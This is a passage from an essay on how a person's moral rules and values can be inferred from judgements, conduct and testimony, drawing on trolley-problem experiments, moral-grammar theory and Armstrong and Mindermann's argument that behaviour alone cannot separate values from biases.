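If Ivy can't see what produces her moral judgements, it may seem that she can only watch what she does, as a stranger would. The American psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1965 that people learn about themselves partly in this way. *Self-Perception Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a student who notices that she constantly reads psychology books and infers that the subject interests her. The student also has to consider the circumstances, since reading the books the night before an exam would be much weaker evidence of interest.

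According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, Bem claimed only that people learn about their attitudes and emotions "partially" from their behaviour. Greenwald (1975) quotes a further restriction, that people do this only "to the extent that information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". This distinguishes Bem's theory from dissonance theory, according to which people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. Suppose an opponent of executions agrees to write an essay defending them, and someone then reminds her of her earlier opinion. On dissonance theory, the reminder should increase her discomfort, so her opinion should change more. On Bem's theory, her opinion should change less, because she now has clearer inner evidence of what she thinks and less need to infer it from the essay.

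So even if Bem is right, Ivy doesn't necessarily have to rely on her behaviour. She can't see her rule, but she can imagine a plumber in place of the surgeon and notice whether she still objects. She is then inferring her rule from evidence that nobody else has unless she reports it. The people who chose between homes seem to have had evidence of this kind, since they knew their own weights better than observers did.

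### Moral rules as a grammar

English speakers can hear that "the big red house" is right and "the red big house" is odd, though few can state the rule. Linguists work out such rules from speakers' judgements of what sounds right. The philosopher John Rawls thought moral theory could begin in the same way, as "the attempt to describe our moral capacity" (*A Theory of Justice*, quoted in the course notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium*). The theorist looks for principles that, combined with a person's factual beliefs, would lead to the moral judgements the person makes.

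John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, has tried to write down part of this grammar. In *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail 2007), he suggests that people are "intuitive lawyers" who classify acts in legal terms without realising it. One of his arguments is that people have finite minds but can judge an unlimited number of new cases, so they must have a finite set of rules that generates the verdicts. This is a good reason to think people follow some procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure resembles law.

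*Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan's review of Mikhail's 2011 book of that name, describes the proposed steps in moral judgment. A person who hears a story first puts the events in order and works out what caused what. She then labels the effects as good or bad and decides which of them the agent intended, presuming good intentions unless she has evidence against them. Finally, she identifies wrongs such as battery and applies rules to them. One rule forbids intentional battery. Another, the doctrine of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent intends only its good effects, these outweigh the bad ones, and no morally better option exists. The doctrine permits diverting a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, but not pushing a man in front of it.

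### The trapdoor

Two people can reach the same verdicts by following different rules. Kate and Liam both think it permissible to divert the trolley and wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Kate follows the rule "do not use a harm as the means to an end". Liam follows "do not harm anyone by personal force", meaning force from one's own muscles, as in a push. They could discuss these two cases at length and still believe that they follow the same rule.

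Suppose the man is standing on a trapdoor and a switch would drop him into the trolley's path. Kate objects, because his death would still be the means of saving the five. Liam doesn't, because gravity moves the man and Liam's muscles move only the switch. In a fourth case, Liam objects and Kate doesn't. Someone has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that diverts the trolley, and will knock a man to his death on the way. The collision involves personal force, but the man's death does nothing to save the five.

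| | Divert | Push | Trapdoor | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kate: no harm as a means** | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |
| **Liam: no harm by personal force** | Allow | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
| **Forbid only if both are present** | Allow | Forbid | Allow | Allow |
| **Forbid if either is present** | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

These are the only four rules that fit the first two verdicts if nothing matters except means and force. The number of possible rules grows very quickly as features are added. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 kinds of case, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to allow or forbid them. Even after verdicts on 31 of the 32 kinds, two rules would remain. Researchers manage with far fewer verdicts because they assume that people's rules are simple and that the features they are testing are the right ones.

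Cushman and his colleagues had found that people object more to killing with physical contact, but contact may not have been the cause. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They stopped people in public places in New York and Boston and asked each of them about one version of the footbridge story. A bystander pushed a man off the bridge with his hands, pushed him off with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor using a switch that was either beside the man or some distance away.

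People judged pushing with the pole about as harshly as pushing with the hands, but clearly worse than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations. The distance to the switch made no detectable difference. Another 91 people judged a man who forces a passenger off an overloaded speedboat to rescue five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing the passenger with the hands averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off 3.3. So people seem to be responding to muscular force rather than touch. Cushman and his colleagues credited people who mentioned touch with explaining their own verdicts, but some of those people may have named something that only accompanied the real cause.

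In Mikhail's data, as Phelan reports them, 10% of people allowed the push and 37% allowed the trapdoor. If the same people had judged both cases, between 27% and 37% would have allowed only the trapdoor. That is at most 41% of those who forbade the push, so most of that group would have sided with Kate, although the results above might suggest that most people are like Liam.

Greene and colleagues then varied means and force separately. People judged it worse for Joe to push a man out of his way to reach the switch than to collide with him while running to it. They did not judge the collision worse than two cases without personal force, including one in which the victim's body stops the trolley. This fits the third rule in the table. The researchers also reanalysed average ratings for 19 of Cushman's stories, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

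| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal force** | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| **Personal force** | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Using a harm as a means lowers the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 points with it. Personal force lowers the rating by 0.66 points when the harm is a means, but not when the harm is a side effect. If everyone followed Kate's rule, personal force would make no difference to the ratings, and if everyone followed Liam's, using the harm as a means would make no difference.

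But the averages don't reveal any single person's rule. Suppose half of a population follows Kate's rule and the other half forbids only harms that involve both features. Everyone would then allow the diversion and the collision, nobody would allow the push, and half would allow the trapdoor. A survey would find the same percentages if everybody had the same rule and was so torn about the trapdoor that they answered at random. Researchers could distinguish this shared uncertainty from disagreement only by questioning the same people about many cases, more than once.

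Personal force is also not the whole explanation. Greene (2016) notes in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that people react badly to firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than pushing. Verdicts also depend on factual beliefs, not just rules. In the footbridge experiment, people who expected Joe's plan to turn out worse in real life than in the story judged it less acceptable. Somebody who condemns the trapdoor might share Liam's rule but doubt that a falling man would stop a trolley.

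Even a reliable difference between two verdicts can have several explanations. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* compares a driver who swerves straight into an old lady with one who hits a scaffold that collapses on her. If people find the scaffold case more acceptable, they may feel less horror at the harm, feel more drawn to the good the act would do, or both.

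### Whether the minority has a different grammar

English speakers usually agree about which sentences are grammatical. Phelan objects that people agree much less about trolley cases. In one of Mikhail's cases, throwing a switch sends the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one. The trolley hits a heavy man on the side track, and his body slows it long enough for five people on the main track to escape. 52% of people said it was impermissible to throw the switch. When an object behind the man slowed the trolley instead, 62% said it was permissible. Mikhail took the more common answer in each case as the considered judgement, and the double effect rule predicted both. But the proportion who said throwing the switch was permissible differed by only 14 points between the cases, from 48% to 62%.

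Greene and colleagues found no difference between two very similar cases. They attribute the earlier result to wording, because the earlier version of the first story called the victim himself a "heavy object".

Treating the majority's answer as the correct output is a particular problem when studying moral disagreement. If 48% of people permit something that 52% forbid, the 48% may have misapplied a shared rule or may have a different one. A researcher who counts their answers as mistakes assumes there is only one grammar. According to Phelan, Rawls himself allowed that people's considered judgements might divide along a few main lines.

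*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural group. It remained unclear outside the West whether this effect depends on the harm being a means. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes an earlier study in which people in 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, but people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept a sacrifice. People everywhere may therefore notice the same features but differ, as Nadia and Omar do, in how much good it takes to outweigh them.

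A person might reject his own moral grammar if he saw it described correctly. If Liam learned that he objects to harm done by muscular force but not to harm done with a switch, he might decide that this was a silly thing to care about. Greene and his colleagues similarly challenge philosophers who accept double effect because it matches their intuitions, since those intuitions seem to depend partly on muscular force. *Against Reflective Equilibrium* goes further and argues, according to the notes, that Rawls's method mostly recovers the workings of fast mental processes, which sacrifice accuracy for speed, and that the result will be about as reliable as Aristotle's physics. That is a serious objection to using a moral grammar to find out what is right, but a weaker one to using it only to describe how Liam judges today. To extrapolate his values, we would also need to know which parts of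 the grammar he would keep.

### Verdicts, conduct and a person's word

Greene's participants judged what an imaginary man might do on a bridge, but didn't face the choice themselves. If Kate were really there, she might open the trapdoor despite the rule she states. That could mean she never held the rule, or that she held it and panicked. Later regret would fit both explanations too, since people can regret doing what their values required.

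Everyday conduct is no easier to interpret. The philosophy professors Schwitzgebel surveyed condemned eating meat but reported eating it anyway. They may still think it wrong, because what people eat also depends on taste, habit and what the restaurant serves. Condemning meat on a questionnaire, by contrast, doesn't require giving anything up. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose rationally, and on that assumption the professors prefer to eat meat. It would be as odd to infer that they have no moral objection as to infer that a student who fails an exam wanted to fail.

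Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that he and Hanson seemed to disagree about how far to trust a person's word about his own morals. His example was Bob, whose Christian upbringing still sways him against abortion, but he didn't say whether he or Hanson would trust Bob more.

Bob says that abortion is wrong, but he also says that his upbringing shouldn't influence his moral views, so both trusting and overruling him are harder than they look. Yudkowsky treats Bob's judgement about abortion as the error. But one could equally take that judgement as a sign of what Bob values, and treat his remark about his upbringing as a fashionable opinion that he has never acted on. We can't tell from his behaviour which statement to dismiss, because he says and does exactly the same things on both accounts.

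### The same acts with opposite values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is completely general. The paper is about how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. It describes a person in two parts. A reward function *R* scores every act in every situation by that person's values. A planner *p* turns these scores into acts, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*), which is what the person does in each situation.

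We can't work out a person's planner *p* and values *R* from their behaviour π alone, just as we can't work out two numbers from their sum. Whatever values we attribute to Kate, some planner would produce her behaviour from them. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the values and does what Kate does. Three accounts of Kate fit her behaviour equally well.

| | Score of what Kate does | Score of anything else | How she chooses |
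|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| **Perfectly self-defeating** | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| **No values** | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits |

Another trolley case would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Kate would do in *every* situation. The trapdoor case let us distinguish her from Liam only because we assumed that both were sincerely and correctly applying rules they accept.

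Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't favour the sensible account of Kate, even though the self-defeating Kate seems absurdly complicated. The researchers measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Kate has to contain enough information to generate all her behaviour. The three accounts in the table contain that and almost nothing more, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

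Suppose it takes a million bits to describe everything Kate would do. An account in the table might need 50 more bits, and a sensible one 1,000 more. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the account in the table is 2⁹⁵⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. For any sensible account, there is also one about as simple that reverses both her values and her way of pursuing them, because the reversal takes only a few extra instructions.

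These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which the researchers support with evidence about how intricate human biases are. The point about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture.

The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's murder pill. If he killed people after taking it, we could say that he had new values and pursued them rationally, or that he still had his old values and the pill had taken control of his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their framework can express both descriptions of the same behaviour. Yudkowsky prefers the second, but nobody could establish it by watching him.

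### What could break the tie

Seeing a person's thought process directly would help us infer what she wants, but even perfect access would leave something to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent is betting so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats hers. She stays in. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win and is relying on his confidence. If we could see her reasoning, we might find that she estimates her chances from the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money. But the parts of a brain have no labels, so we would still have to work out that the part we were looking at was estimating her chances.

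People nevertheless judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In a standard version, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. This rules out the possibility that Kate always defeats her own aims, but it can lead us to mistake a regular failing for a value. If a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes accepts nine out of every ten he is offered, the formula implies that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to him than refusing, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about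 2.2. To avoid this conclusion, we have to assume something else, for example that his wish to stop is better evidence of his values than his craving is.

A smoker's own testimony can't supply such an assumption by itself, because what he says is part of the behaviour to be explained. A perfectly self-defeating smoker would also misreport his values. His statements are therefore evidence about his values only if we assume that they are at least roughly sincere and accurate. The experiments on self-knowledge don't remove the need for this assumption. When Morris and his colleagues compared people's reports with their choices of homes, they assumed that the choices revealed what people valued.

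It is reasonable to assume that people's reports about themselves are evidence of their values, and without some such assumption nobody could understand anyone. But these reports conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook their own biases. They also describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. We could trust what people say after an argument more than what they said before it, or their calm statements more than their angry ones, but we can't justify either choice from the reports alone unless we already trust some of them more than others.

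Ordinary assumptions about people are enough to rule out that Kate secretly wants the five to die, and probably to establish that most people value their children and dislike pain. They help much less with Carl. Two psychologists could know everything he has ever said and done about executions and still interpret his belief in desert differently. One might take it to be a terminal value, and the other might take it to be anger that distorts his concern for public safety. They would then disagree about whether his dispute with Ben is radical, and observing him for longer would not settle this unless they first agreed on what counts as an error.
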